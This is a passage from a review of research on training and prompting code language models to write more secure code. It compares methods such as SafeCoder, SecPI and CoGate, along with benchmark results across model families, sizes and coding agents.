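| CodeLlama-7B | 47.6% → 69.8% | 22.1% → 34.9% | 8.9% → 22.9% | 40% → 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.5% → 66.4% | 30.1% → 31.3% | 12.5% → 18.3% | 42% → 58% |
| StarCoder-1B | 55.4% → 67.5% | 15.3% → 12.7% | 6.1% → 7.4% | 40% → 58% |
| CodeGen2-7B | 48.8% → 57.0% | 20.7% → 20.9% | 7.4% → 7.5% | 36% → 36% |

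The method worked on all four models when measured with CodeQL, but the secure-and-correct rate rose unevenly, by 14 points for CodeLlama, 5.8 for Mistral and almost nothing for the other two. StarCoder's gain of 1.3 points amounts to one or two of CWEval's 119 tasks.

Part of CodeLlama's gain has little to do with security. Li and colleagues mixed ordinary coding exercises into the training and did not train a version on the exercises alone. If the share of working programs that were secure had stayed at 40%, the rise in working programs would still have lifted the secure-and-correct rate from 8.9% to about 14%. So roughly 5 of the 14 percentage points gained probably come from CodeLlama producing working code more often.

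The training snippets cover all 44 of CWEBench's weakness types, so these gains are on types the models were trained on. The abstract says CWEBench has no overlap with the training data, but this means only that Li and colleagues removed near-copies of the test scenarios. The gains do seem to be real, because Li and colleagues checked by hand 291 programs that CodeQL had rated secure and agreed with every rating. CodeQL was far more accurate here than in the hand check of 42 programs described earlier, perhaps because many of CWEBench's scenarios come from CodeQL's own examples.

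Training on the smaller set of 856 vulnerable and repaired pairs raised the security rate in Go from 37.9% to 81.0% for CodeLlama, from 43.9% to 77.0% for Mistral and from 57.0% to 76.6% for StarCoder, but lowered it from 54.2% to 43.3% for CodeGen2. CodeGen2's HumanEval score also dropped from 15.3% to 8.1%. Li and colleagues don't explain these declines. They used the same LoRA settings for all three seven-billion-parameter models. Without another run at different settings, it is unclear whether the method fails on the CodeGen2 family or the settings were wrong for it.

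SafeCoder's released models did worse on CWEval than the pretrained models. The share of programs that were both secure and correct fell from 8.9% to 7.1% for CodeLlama and from 12.5% to 11.5% for Mistral. It fell because fewer programs worked. The share of working programs dropped from 22.1% to 14.9% for CodeLlama and from 30.1% to 21.7% for Mistral. Among working programs, however, the secure share rose from 40% to 48% for CodeLlama and from 42% to 53% for Mistral.

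### When training on secure code backfires

Results differ most clearly between families in the work of Chen and colleagues, who developed Tree-like Self-Play. They trained three models on secure C and C++ functions covering 110 weakness types, then tested them on 150 prompts covering 40 other types. The table shows how many vulnerabilities a judge found in the resulting programs and, in brackets, the share of HumanEval exercises solved on the first attempt.

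| Model | No training | SFT on secure code | Self-play without risk nodes | Tree-like Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 64 (34.5%) | 50 (32.1%) | 42 (33.3%) | 34 (34.3%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 30 (51.6%) | 58 (73.3%) | 41 (70.0%) | 26 (55.0%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 37 (49.8%) | 56 (61.2%) | 46 (55.7%) | 32 (55.3%) |

Plain SFT on secure code cut the number of vulnerabilities in CodeLlama's code by about a fifth but nearly doubled it for the larger Qwen model. Self-play on whole programs also lowered the number for CodeLlama but raised it for both Qwen models. Only the version with risk nodes lowered it for all three models.

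Chen and colleagues attribute the Qwen result to SFT memorising particular fixes. But memorisation should have left results on new weakness types unchanged, and they got much worse. Training on C functions also raised the larger Qwen's score on HumanEval's Python exercises by 22 points, and it can't have learned that much Python from C. More likely, the untrained model often failed to give a complete answer in the expected form, and training corrected that. Sun and colleagues started from a Qwen2.5-Coder-7B that solved 82.7% of the same exercises, so the model can clearly do better than 51.6% with the right version or prompt. If the untrained Qwen also left many of the C programs unfinished, they contained less code to find fault with, and its low count of 30 is weak evidence of security.

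This can't be the full explanation, because the two self-play versions of the smaller Qwen had nearly the same HumanEval score, 55.7% and 55.3%, yet the judge found 46 vulnerabilities in one and 32 in the other. Functional tests on the C programs would help settle the question, and even the programs' average length would be informative.

Another weak point is that Chen and colleagues used a language model to judge the C and C++ programs, because compiling so many was impractical. When Dai and colleagues tried language models as judges, the models flagged nearly every safe program. A judge with that tendency will report more problems in longer programs, regardless of their quality, which would make SFT look more harmful.

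The numbers are also small. With Tree-like Self-Play, the number of files with at least one reported vulnerability fell from 51 to 27 for CodeLlama, from 26 to 21 for the larger Qwen and from 29 to 27 for the smaller one. With 150 prompts and one program for each, chance could produce a difference of about 12 to 15 files. CodeLlama's improvement is well beyond that, but both Qwen improvements are within it. After SFT, the Qwens had 13 and 17 more files with reported vulnerabilities, which is close to the limit of what chance could explain. The abstract's figure of 24.5% fewer vulnerabilities on new types is an average of 47% for CodeLlama and about 13% for each Qwen.

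What the test contained is unclear. One passage describes 150 samples from DiverseVul, which also supplied the training code, and another describes the 40 weakness types in "CodeQL's standard benchmark". The first is more likely, since DiverseVul has 150 weakness types, which equals 110 plus 40.

### The same models in new languages

Chen and colleagues also took the models trained on C and C++ and tested them on Python, JavaScript, Go and Ruby. They used GPT-4o to write the prompts from programs in SafeCoder's dataset. The table again shows the number of vulnerabilities.

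| Model | No training | SFT on secure code | Self-play without risk nodes | Tree-like Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 115 | 110 | 103 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 106 | 140 | 142 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 93 | 107 | 130 | 41 |

The CodeLlama row contains the suspect counts mentioned earlier, so it is best ignored. The Qwen results are much like those in the previous table, except that Tree-like Self-Play now cuts the number of reported vulnerabilities by about half. Unfinished programs don't explain this drop as easily, because the larger Qwen's HumanEval score rose from 51.6% to 58.9% with this training, so its programs had, if anything, become more complete.

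Tree-like Self-Play therefore seems to work on Qwen as well as on CodeLlama, though the evidence comes more from new languages than from new weakness types. The case for plain SFT on secure code is much weaker, because SFT did little for CodeLlama in Python, as an earlier table showed, and raised the Qwen models' counts in both of these tests.

A team would need fairly few resources to test whether SFT backfires on its own model. It would need to start from a version that already follows instructions, because otherwise training could raise the scores just by teaching the model to answer.

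### How often SafeCoder breaks working programs

Security rates can be similar across model families even when fine-tuning breaks much more working code in some families than in others. Dai and colleagues took the programs that each untuned model had written correctly and securely, then checked how many stopped working after the model was fine-tuned with SafeCoder. They did the same for CodeGuard+, which doesn't change the model's weights, so its results give a rough idea of how many programs break for reasons other than fine-tuning. The program counts are approximations calculated from the published percentages.

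| Model | BigCodeBench programs | Broken, SafeCoder | Broken, CodeGuard+ | SecCodePLT programs | Broken, SafeCoder | Broken, CodeGuard+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 310 | 21% | 17% | 38 | 42% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 222 | 28% | 40% | 41 | 32% | 27% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 149 | 73% | 34% | 43 | 63% | 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 69 | 84% | 9% | 33 | 27% | 45% |
| StarCoder-1B | 19 | 53% | 58% | 75 | 21% | 15% |

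On BigCodeBench, SafeCoder broke far more of CodeLlama's and Mistral's programs than CodeGuard+ did. These are the two models for which Li and colleagues found fewer working programs after SafeCoder training, so the two studies support each other. However, Dai and colleagues helped CodeGuard+ by correcting the many indentation errors in its output for both models before running the tests. If SafeCoder's output had similar errors, they account for some of its broken programs. On SecCodePLT, Mistral did no worse with SafeCoder than with CodeGuard+, so only CodeLlama did worse with SafeCoder on both benchmarks.

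Qwen and DeepSeek, which were not in the original SafeCoder experiment, lost the smallest shares of their programs on BigCodeBench. However, SafeCoder also left Qwen's security rate on these tasks almost unchanged. The losses may therefore be small because the training had little effect overall, rather than because the method works better on newer families.

In the same breakdown, 12% of Mistral's secure programs on BigCodeBench became insecure after SafeCoder training, compared with no more than about 3% for the other models. The other three methods gave Mistral almost the same figure, between 12 and 13%, although they work in completely different ways. The most likely cause is therefore Mistral's inconsistency from one attempt to the next, rather than SafeCoder.

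### Fine-tuning commercial models

Some companies let customers fine-tune their closed models without access to the weights. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, from May 2026, used these services to train GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash with LoRA, and trained a DeepSeek R1 model with 32 billion parameters. Before and after training, each model completed ten risky programs in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, ten times per program.

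The table shows the reduction in total severity (the sum of the danger scores for all weaknesses found) and in the number of programs with any weakness. For comparison, it includes the best prompting method, in which the model first writes its own instructions for secure coding.

| Model | Fine-tuning, severity | Fine-tuning, flawed programs | Prompting, severity | Prompting, flawed programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
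| GPT-4.1 | −80.5% | −65.8% | −69.3% | −54.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −80.8% | −63.0% | −58.8% | −46.3% |
| o4-mini | −75.5% | −62.8% | −56.0% | −41.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | −82.8% | −67.8% | −52.8% | −39.8% |
| GPT-5 | not available | not available | −65.3% | −50.0% |

According to the abstract, improvements are "highly strategy- and model-dependent". The results do depend heavily on whether a model is fine-tuned or prompted, and the prompting results vary between models. But the fine-tuning results hardly vary between models. They vary much more by language, with the number of flawed programs falling by 87% in Go, 80% in Python, 51% in JavaScript and 41% in Java.

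The models agree because the training examples were secure completions of the same ten programs that the researchers used for testing. The experiment therefore measures how well each model can learn answers it has been given, and does not test it on weaknesses or programs outside the set.

The number of flawed Java programs Gemini wrote fell by only 28%, even though it had trained on secure answers to the same programs used in the test. CodeQL scanned for every kind of weakness in this study, including many unrelated to the scenario. Missing checks on user input were especially persistent.

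Fine-tuning also introduced new types of weakness, in a share of cases that ranged from 7.5% for DeepSeek to 15% for GPT-4.1, where a case is one scenario in one language. In a typical example, which also occurred with prompting, the model adds a text pattern to check user input. The pattern checks input as intended, but some inputs take so long to check that an attacker could use them to stall the server. The study didn't test whether any of the programs worked.

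### Whose mistakes the data should contain

To test directly whether training data transfers, researchers could collect the mistakes of two models from different families and train a separate copy of each model on each set. If a Llama model improved as much from a Qwen model's mistakes as from its own, teams could share their data. Such experiments seem to be rare. ProSec uses a different set for each model, which is sensible if models make different mistakes, but it doesn't show that the extra work is necessary.

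The training loss affects how much it matters whether a model would make the mistakes in its training data. In the RSA key example, SafeCoder's two losses together gave the short key a downward push of 1.2, twice its probability of 0.6. If a model from another family gave the short key a probability of 0.01, the push would be only 0.02. SafeCoder's losses therefore have little effect on mistakes that the model is already unlikely to make.

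DPO, the usual preference-training loss, behaves differently from SafeCoder's loss. If β = 1 and the two programs differ in one token, the first push against the vulnerable token is 0.5 whatever its probability. DPO therefore also trains the model against mistakes it rarely makes, which changes its weights for no benefit. So a dataset built from another model's mistakes may be a poor choice for preference training but nearly harmless, though less useful, for SafeCoder.

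*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* found that its five models mostly produced the same types of weakness at similar rates. However, only o4-mini and DeepSeek wrote servers that an attacker could trick into sending requests to other machines, and only GPT-5 wrote slow regular expressions without any special prompting. Two models can share a weakness type and still need different fixes, but this overlap suggests that much of one model's fine-tuning data should be relevant to another.

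Secure-Instruct comes closest to a test, because GPT-4o and Claude wrote the vulnerable programs and four other models trained on them. Li and colleagues compared training on the 856 pairs with training on 865 secure snippets without vulnerable counterparts. The vulnerable programs brought no consistent benefit, and security rates on CWEBench were nearly the same: 64.4% with pairs and 61.9% without for CodeLlama, 49.0% and 49.1% for CodeGen2, 61.3% and 62.0% for Mistral, and 63.4% and 66.2% for StarCoder.

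One possible reason is that a program written to be vulnerable on purpose differs from the insecure code a model usually produces by mistake. But the comparison is confounded, because the snippets covered every combination of weakness type and language and the pairs covered only half. The vulnerable programs may have made up for the pairs' narrower coverage.

There is little sign that a model's own mistakes are much better negative training examples than vulnerable code from elsewhere. In the Python test by Chen and colleagues, penalising the model's own continuations beat SafeCoder, which penalises vulnerable code from GitHub, by only two points. The two methods also use different losses, so the difference in data may not explain the gap. Good answers can be more useful when they come from another model, since SecPI gained more from DeepSeek R1's solutions than from QwQ's own.

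Sun and colleagues edited the weights of six models using the same 710 repairs for each, even where a model already wrote secure code. They didn't filter the repairs because that would have given each model a different set and made the models harder to compare. A second run with only the repairs each model needed would have shown whether tailoring the data improves security or reduces the damage to ordinary coding.

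These results suggest that security data built for one model will usually be of some use to another. Before training, a team can check whether the data is likely to help by running its own model on the dataset's tasks and counting how many of the listed mistakes the model makes.

### Small security models that steer larger ones

CoSec, a method from 2024, trains a small security model and runs it beside a larger base model, whose weights never change. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CoGATE*, explain how CoSec and its successor CoSec+ choose each token:

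1. Both models compute probabilities for the next token.
2. The security model proposes a token x, drawn from its own probabilities.
3. The program accepts x if B(x)/S(x) is greater than a threshold, usually 0.3, where B(x) is the base model's probability for x and S(x) is the security model's.
4. Otherwise, it draws a token from the base model's probabilities instead.

The rule uses the security model's choice unless that choice is much less likely under the base model. This can have odd results. In the user-name program, with the same invented probabilities as before, the base model gives 0.2 to the safe `execl` and 0.8 to `sprintf`.

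| Security model's probability for `execl` | B/S for `execl` | Proposal accepted? | Final chance of `execl` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.33 | Yes | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | No | 18% |

When the security model strongly favours the safe function, the ratio falls below 0.3 and the rule rejects the proposal. The base model then chooses instead, and safe code is slightly less likely than with no steering. A security model can therefore help only where the base model is already reasonably likely to choose the safe function.

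Hu and colleagues focus on the opposite problem, a security model that is uncertain because the code is unlike its training data. Suppose it spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Each token then has S(x) = 1/50,000, and the rule accepts any token to which the base model gives a probability above 0.3/50,000, or six in a million. Almost any token that makes some sense will pass, and the choice among them contains no information about security. This does little harm when the base model gives nearly all its probability to one token, because few others pass the threshold, but when both models are uncertain, the steering inserts random tokens.

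Their remedy, CoGate, adds a check before step 2. It uses the security model only if that model's highest token probability exceeds a threshold τ, and otherwise uses the base model alone. With τ near 0, CoGate is the same as CoSec+, and with τ near 1 it almost never uses the security model. A second version checks entropy instead, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread.

The check doesn't change the result in the second row of the table, because the ratio rule still rejects the proposal. With τ above 0.6, the check would also block the useful proposal in the first row. Hu and colleagues recognise that a stricter gate keeps out noise but also discards some good suggestions.

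CoGate was tested on six models from four families: CodeGen, StarCoder, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. It beat CoSec+ in most settings. For StarCoder-7B, the security rate rose from 77.2% to 82.6%, and the share of CWEval tasks with at least one secure and correct program in ten attempts rose from 32.8% to 35.2%. The largest gain for any model on the CWEval measure was 12.6 points, though allowing ten attempts makes that measure lenient.

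Hu and colleagues also describe CWEval's weakness types as unseen in training. This is doubtful if they used CoSec's usual training dataset, because its nine weakness types include path traversal, which CWEval also tests.

The method works in four model families, but mostly with a new security model trained for each. A security model can't move freely between families because the rule compares its probability for a token with the base model's probability for the same token, so both models must split text into tokens in the same way. If one model treats `execl` as a single token and the other splits it into `exec` and `l`, the rule has no matching probabilities to compare. Models from different developers usually split text differently. CoGate and CoSec+ also train the security model to imitate the base model before teaching it about security, which ties it more closely to that base model.

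Within a model family, the obvious way to use CoSec is to train one small security model and attach it to larger base models. Sun and colleagues tested CoSec on six base models and found that it improved security only a little on trained weakness types, and could even reduce it when the security model was much smaller than the base model. The programs a small model rates as likely may be worse in every respect, including security, than those a large model rates as likely. On weakness types held out of training, CoSec's results stayed close to those of the untuned model. Running two models also made generation two to three times slower.

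A scoring model avoids the problem with tokens because it reads finished programs as text. SecCoderX's scoring model needs training only once and can then grade programs from any model family. But each new code model still has to go through its own reinforcement learning.

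## Results across model sizes, and what stronger models change

Most of the experiments so far used models with one to seven billion parameters. The models that professional programmers now rely on are much larger and much better at coding. Security training could be pointless for these models if they respond less to it or already write secure code.

### The same training at different sizes

The fairest way to test the effect of model size is to train several models from one family in the same way. He and Vechev did this with SVEN, their trained prefix, on three sizes of CodeGen. For all three, the security rate was about 60% without the prefix and above 85% with it. The middle model did best, at 92.3%. The prefix for vulnerable code lowered the rate by 22 to 25 points at every size. The table shows the share of HumanEval exercises that each model solved.

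| Parameters | One attempt | One attempt, SVEN | 100 attempts | 100 attempts, SVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 6.7% | 6.0% | 18.6% | 19.3% |
| 2.7 billion | 14.0% | 11.7% | 41.6% | 41.0% |
| 6.1 billion | 18.6% | 16.9% | 52.2% | 50.9% |

The largest CodeGen model solved nearly three times as many exercises on the first attempt as the smallest, but without SVEN their security rates were about the same.

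The security test had only 18 scenarios. Under the assumptions used earlier, that gives each rate a margin of error of about 16 points, so the test could have missed a moderate trend with model size. It also did not measure whether the programs worked. When Fu and colleagues required the middle model's programs to work as well, most of that model's gain disappeared.

SafeCoder's results for StarCoder-1B and 3B were also within a point of each other, but those models are old. Wu and colleagues trained newer models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 7B, with their reinforcement learning method, SecCoderX, and with two rival methods. The combined score in the table gives each secure program credit for how well it does the task, averaged over CyberSecEval and CWEval. HumanEval+ is HumanEval with stricter tests.

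| Training | Combined, 3B | Combined, 7B | HumanEval+, 3B | HumanEval+, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 32.5% | 75.0% | 79.9% |
| SecCoderX | 31.9% | 35.8% | 77.7% | 82.7% |
| SafeCoder | 19.5% | 20.2% | 54.3% | 62.1% |
| ProSec | 13.1% | 20.5% | 68.8% | 59.5% |

SecCoderX raised the smaller model's combined score by 3.5 points and the larger one's by 3.4. These gains are close partly by coincidence, because the smaller model gained more on CWEval (3.9 points against 1.4) and the larger one gained more on CyberSecEval (5.3 against 3.0). Neither benchmark gives much reason to expect the gain to depend on model size.

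A model's existing coding ability seems to matter more than its size. SafeCoder raised CodeLlama-7B's HumanEval+ score from 26% to 35% but cut the score of Qwen, which has less than half as many parameters, by 21 points. A weak coder can learn from the ordinary exercises in SafeCoder's training mix, but a model that already codes better than the example answers will probably get worse by imitating them. SafeEdit, which uses the same kind of exercises, also damaged Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A team using SafeCoder on a strong model should therefore replace the ordinary training data first, perhaps with the model's own correct answers.

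### SecPI from 14 to 70 billion parameters

SecPI, which trains a model to look for weaknesses before it writes code, is the best source of results on larger models. Wang and colleagues applied it to four reasoning models, three of them distilled from DeepSeek R1. Each cell shows the result before and after training, in per cent.

| Model | CWEval, secure and correct | CWEval, secure share of working programs | BaxBench, secure and correct | BaxBench, secure share of working programs | LiveCodeBench |
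|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 29.6 → 37.1 | 53.7 → 75.4 | 7.3 → 9.3 | 56.9 → 78.9 | 52.0 → 45.0 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 46.9 → 54.1 | 63.4 → 85.2 | 15.7 → 17.3 | 64.8 → 81.7 | 53.2 → 55.3 |
| QwQ 32B | 48.2 → 62.2 | 57.5 → 87.5 | 18.4 → 22.0 | 63.6 → 84.2 | 59.4 → 52.6 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 40.8 → 49.2 | 60.9 → 79.8 | 8.1 → 10.1 | 52.5 → 86.0 | 53.8 → 55.3 |

The two distilled Qwen models give the cleanest comparison of sizes. Their gains on CWEval are almost identical in points, but the larger model looks better in relative terms. Out of every 100 working programs, the number with a security hole fell from 46 to 25 for the smaller model, a 47% cut, and from 37 to 15 for the larger one, a 60% cut.

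QwQ and the distilled Qwen both have 32 billion parameters, but QwQ's secure-and-correct rate on CWEval rose by twice as much. So how a model learned to reason may matter more than its size. QwQ learned through reinforcement learning, while the distilled Qwen imitated DeepSeek R1, which is also SecPI's teacher. QwQ may have gained more because it had more left to learn from R1's answers.

The Llama model is five times as large as the smaller Qwen but gained only one point more. It also comes from a different model family, so its result can't be attributed to size.

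On average, the secure-and-correct rate rose by 9.3 points on CWEval but by only 2.3 on BaxBench, whose tasks are whole web backends. The models did so badly on BaxBench before SecPI training that Wang and colleagues first trained them on its format. They converted 484 programming problems into descriptions of servers, combined each with 14 web frameworks, and trained the models on solutions that passed functional tests. The baseline scores come from the models after this format training, so it doesn't inflate SecPI's gain.

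Security training raised the secure share of working programs by an average of 23 points on both benchmarks. The secure-and-correct rate rose less on BaxBench because few of the backends worked. For the smaller Qwen, about 13% did, and more than half of those were already secure. Fixing every insecure one without breaking anything would have raised the secure-and-correct rate by only 5.5 points.

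If 13% of a model's programs work, a 23-point rise in the secure share adds 3 points to the secure-and-correct rate. If 90% work, the same rise adds about 21 points. A strong coding model that still makes security mistakes therefore has more to gain from this training than a weak one, if the training works equally well on both.

On LiveCodeBench, a test of general coding ability, two models lost about 7 points and two gained about 2. Wang and colleagues report a largest loss of 6.8 points, but their table shows a loss of 7.0 for the smaller Qwen. They suggest that QwQ's score fell because models trained with reinforcement learning forget more during further training. That may be right for QwQ, but it doesn't explain the loss in the smaller Qwen, which is a distilled model. Each model had only one attempt at each problem, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

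PurpCode also has 32 billion parameters, but its secure-and-correct rate on CWEval was 30.9%, well below both SecPI models of that size. On BaxBench it scored 18.4%, slightly better than the distilled Qwen with SecPI (17.3%), although Wang and colleagues describe PurpCode as worse. It solved 26.3% of the LiveCodeBench problems, about half as many as the SecPI models of its size. PurpCode started from a Qwen model that had not been trained to reason, so much of the gap may have existed before either team's security training.

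### What the newest models write by default

The strongest models still wrote insecure code in 2025, so they had not made the training unnecessary. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and Chibotaru found that OpenAI's o1, the best-performing model they tested, wrote a correct backend 60% of the time. On average, they successfully attacked more than half of each model's correct programs.

Since then, models have become far better at writing code that works. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models on 200 tasks from two established benchmarks. The models solved 83 to 95% of the tasks correctly, up from 44 to 61% for an earlier generation. But only 24 to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the security flaw that the task was designed to provoke. For every model, more than half of the working answers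 contained the flaw. Checkmarx, which sells software for finding such flaws, paid for the study but says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

Veracode, another security company, has tracked more than 100 models. *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* (Trent, 2026) reports that they wrote secure code on an average of 56% of tasks, barely up from 55% a year earlier. Large models did not do meaningfully better than small ones, and models specialised in coding did no better than general ones (51% against 52%). Reasoning models did slightly better than the others (56% against 51%). The best model in the summer of 2026, GPT-5.5, reached 68%.

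An average over 100 models is a poor guide to the best ones because it includes many that few people use. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* that Claude and GPT-6 led Veracode's ranking by the end of October, and that progress was still slow.

These results are hard to combine. GPT-5.5 scored 68% in Veracode's tests but no more than 36% in the Checkmarx-funded study, which also required the code to work. On the short tasks that Santos de Moura and colleagues used, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a working but insecure program only 13% of the time. The tasks and scoring evidently affect the results more than the choice among leading models does. All of these tests concentrate on risky situations, so none of them measures the rate of flaws in everyday code. In all of them, security has improved much less than coding ability, as was also true of CodeGen.

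### What models write when told to take care

A model that writes insecure code by default may still be able to write secure code. If it can, fine-tuning it to do so by default should take much less data than teaching it a new skill.

Wang and colleagues measured this gap directly in the SecPI experiments by testing the untrained models with a short reminder to write secure code, and with SecPI's longer, step-by-step instruction. The table gives the secure-and-correct rates on CWEval.

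| Model | No mention of security | Short reminder | SecPI's instruction | SecPI training, no mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 29.6% | 31.1% | 32.9% | 37.1% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 46.9% | 41.8% | 48.1% | 54.1% |
| QwQ 32B | 48.2% | 54.1% | 60.7% | 62.2% |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 40.8% | 45.7% | 46.7% | 49.2% |

The instruction alone gave nearly 90% of the gain from training for QwQ, about 70% for Llama, 44% for the smaller distilled Qwen and 17% for the larger one. The short reminder made the larger distilled Qwen worse. Neither size nor family predicts how well prompting will work, so a team would need to test it on its own model.

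The models' written reasoning helps explain the gap. By default, the smaller distilled Qwen mentioned the weakness that a CWEval task was testing 17.0% of the time, the larger one 13.6% and Llama 17.5%. The larger Qwen was therefore no more likely than the smaller one to mention the weakness unprompted. With SecPI's instruction, these figures rose to between 31 and 37%, and after training to between 44 and 49%. The models could evidently identify many weaknesses that they didn't mention when the task left security out.

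*SecureForge* ran a similar audit in May 2026 on newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models produced code with a detectable weakness 23% of the time, even when the prompt requested secure code and named the relevant weaknesses. In 12.7% of cases, the flawed program also passed its unit tests, so a programmer who relied on the tests would have accepted it.

The 23% is easy to misread, like the 40% from the Copilot study. It measures how often models fail on tasks selected for causing failures. The researchers had a language model write harmless-sounding Python tasks based on MITRE's catalogue, then kept the ones that had led to flawed code. They used half of these to improve their prompts and held back 250 for the audit. They call their results a lower bound because Python rules out most memory errors, but selecting tasks this way raises the figure, probably by more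 than using Python lowers it.

The request for security was also rather weak. The milder prompt mainly told the model to write production code without debugging output. The stronger one added that a static analyser would check the code and that the model should "be sure to write code that is secure!" Unlike SecPI's instruction, neither prompt gave the model a procedure for finding weaknesses.

Automatically optimised prompts cut the rate of weaknesses by up to 48%, so the audit doesn't show that the models were unable to do better. Semgrep, a static analyser, both guided the optimisation and graded the result, so part of this improvement may be specific to Semgrep. Even so, a good share of the remaining flaws seems to come from what the model focuses on rather than from missing knowledge.

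Another of the audit's comparisons supports the same conclusion. Models produced fewer flaws on tasks written directly from MITRE's descriptions of weaknesses than on tasks with every hint of a weakness removed. The researchers attribute this to safety training, which may have made models wary of requests that look malicious. A simpler explanation is that any mention of a weakness reminds the model to avoid it. The way the researchers selected the harmless-sounding tasks could also explain some of the difference.

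Strong models therefore need fine-tuning less to supply fixes, as SafeCoder does, than to make careful behaviour the default, as SecPI does. This helps developers of the strongest models, who have no better model to use as a teacher. QwQ's security improved even when it trained on its own answers, and it lost 3.6 points on LiveCodeBench, compared with 6.8 when DeepSeek R1 was the teacher.

Users of closed models can't change the default this way, but they can change the prompt. Optimising one with *SecureForge* costs about $150 on average. The optimised prompt may not work on another model, so they may have to repeat the process when they switch. Prompts can also reduce a model's coding ability. On LiveCodeBench, whose problems have nothing to do with security, a short security reminder lowered o4-mini's score from 73.1% to 69.0% and o3's from 59.4% to 52.3%.

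### Agents that work on whole projects

Many programmers now use a coding agent, a model with tools to read and edit a project's files and run commands over many steps. An agent can look up how a project handles passwords or checks permissions, which a model writing a single function can't. This could make its code safer or expose the model to more examples of insecure code.

So far, agents' code works much more often than it is secure. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tested six leading agents on 450 tasks that described only what the code should do, and checked function and security separately. The code usually passed the functional tests but rarely passed the security tests.

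In April 2026, the entry with the highest security score in Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* was GPT-5.5 in the coding tool Cursor, with 84.9% of its solutions correct and 24.0% secure. In OpenAI's own tool, Codex, 62.6% of the same model's solutions were correct and 22.4% were secure. The choice of tool therefore made a difference of 22 points in correctness but less than 2 in security. Endor Labs sells security software, but that is unlikely to explain why the tools differ so much more in correctness than in security.

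Everyday work looks less alarming. *SecureForge* analyzes 203 Python tasks from real sessions in which people used coding agents on their own projects. The agents' changes introduced at least one problem that Semgrep could detect in 22 tasks (11%) and removed at least one in 4. In total, they added 53 warnings and removed 21. Not every warning is an exploitable vulnerability, and Semgrep will have missed other problems. Still, a project that accepts such changes every day will gain problems faster than it loses them.

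Existing code can make this worse. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) is about agents that copy flaws from the project they are working on. Agents read other files to match the project's style, which can lead them to repeat an old vulnerability in new code.

*A.S.E 2.0* (2026) introduces a benchmark for studying which parts of a project have this influence. It has 145 tasks based on 144 publicly reported vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects, and two experts marked the existing code that matters for the security of each task. These labels let researchers check whether an agent read the relevant code before writing its own. If it did and still wrote vulnerable code, security training might help, but better search won't.

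None of the fine-tuning experiments covered here tested a security-trained model in this setting. They used single functions, short programs or, in BaxBench, a backend written from scratch in one answer. It is therefore unknown whether a model trained to prefer `execl` would still choose it in a project full of `system` calls, or whether a habit of looking for weaknesses would last through dozens of edits. *SecureForge*'s optimised prompts did improve results on the 203 real tasks, but *SecureForge* had condensed each session into a single request, so this didn't test work over many steps either.

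The evidence on larger models is also limited. The largest security-trained model of known size in these experiments is SecPI's Llama, with 70 billion parameters. Researchers have also fine-tuned GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash through the model developers' services, but they tested those models on the same programs they had used for training.

Outsiders can't easily close this gap, because training a model directly requires its weights, and the companies with the strongest models keep those private. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's own reports are the only source on what they do during training to make code more secure. GPT-5.5's lead in Veracode's summer tests could come from security training, longer reasoning or better data, and testing the finished model can't separate these causes.
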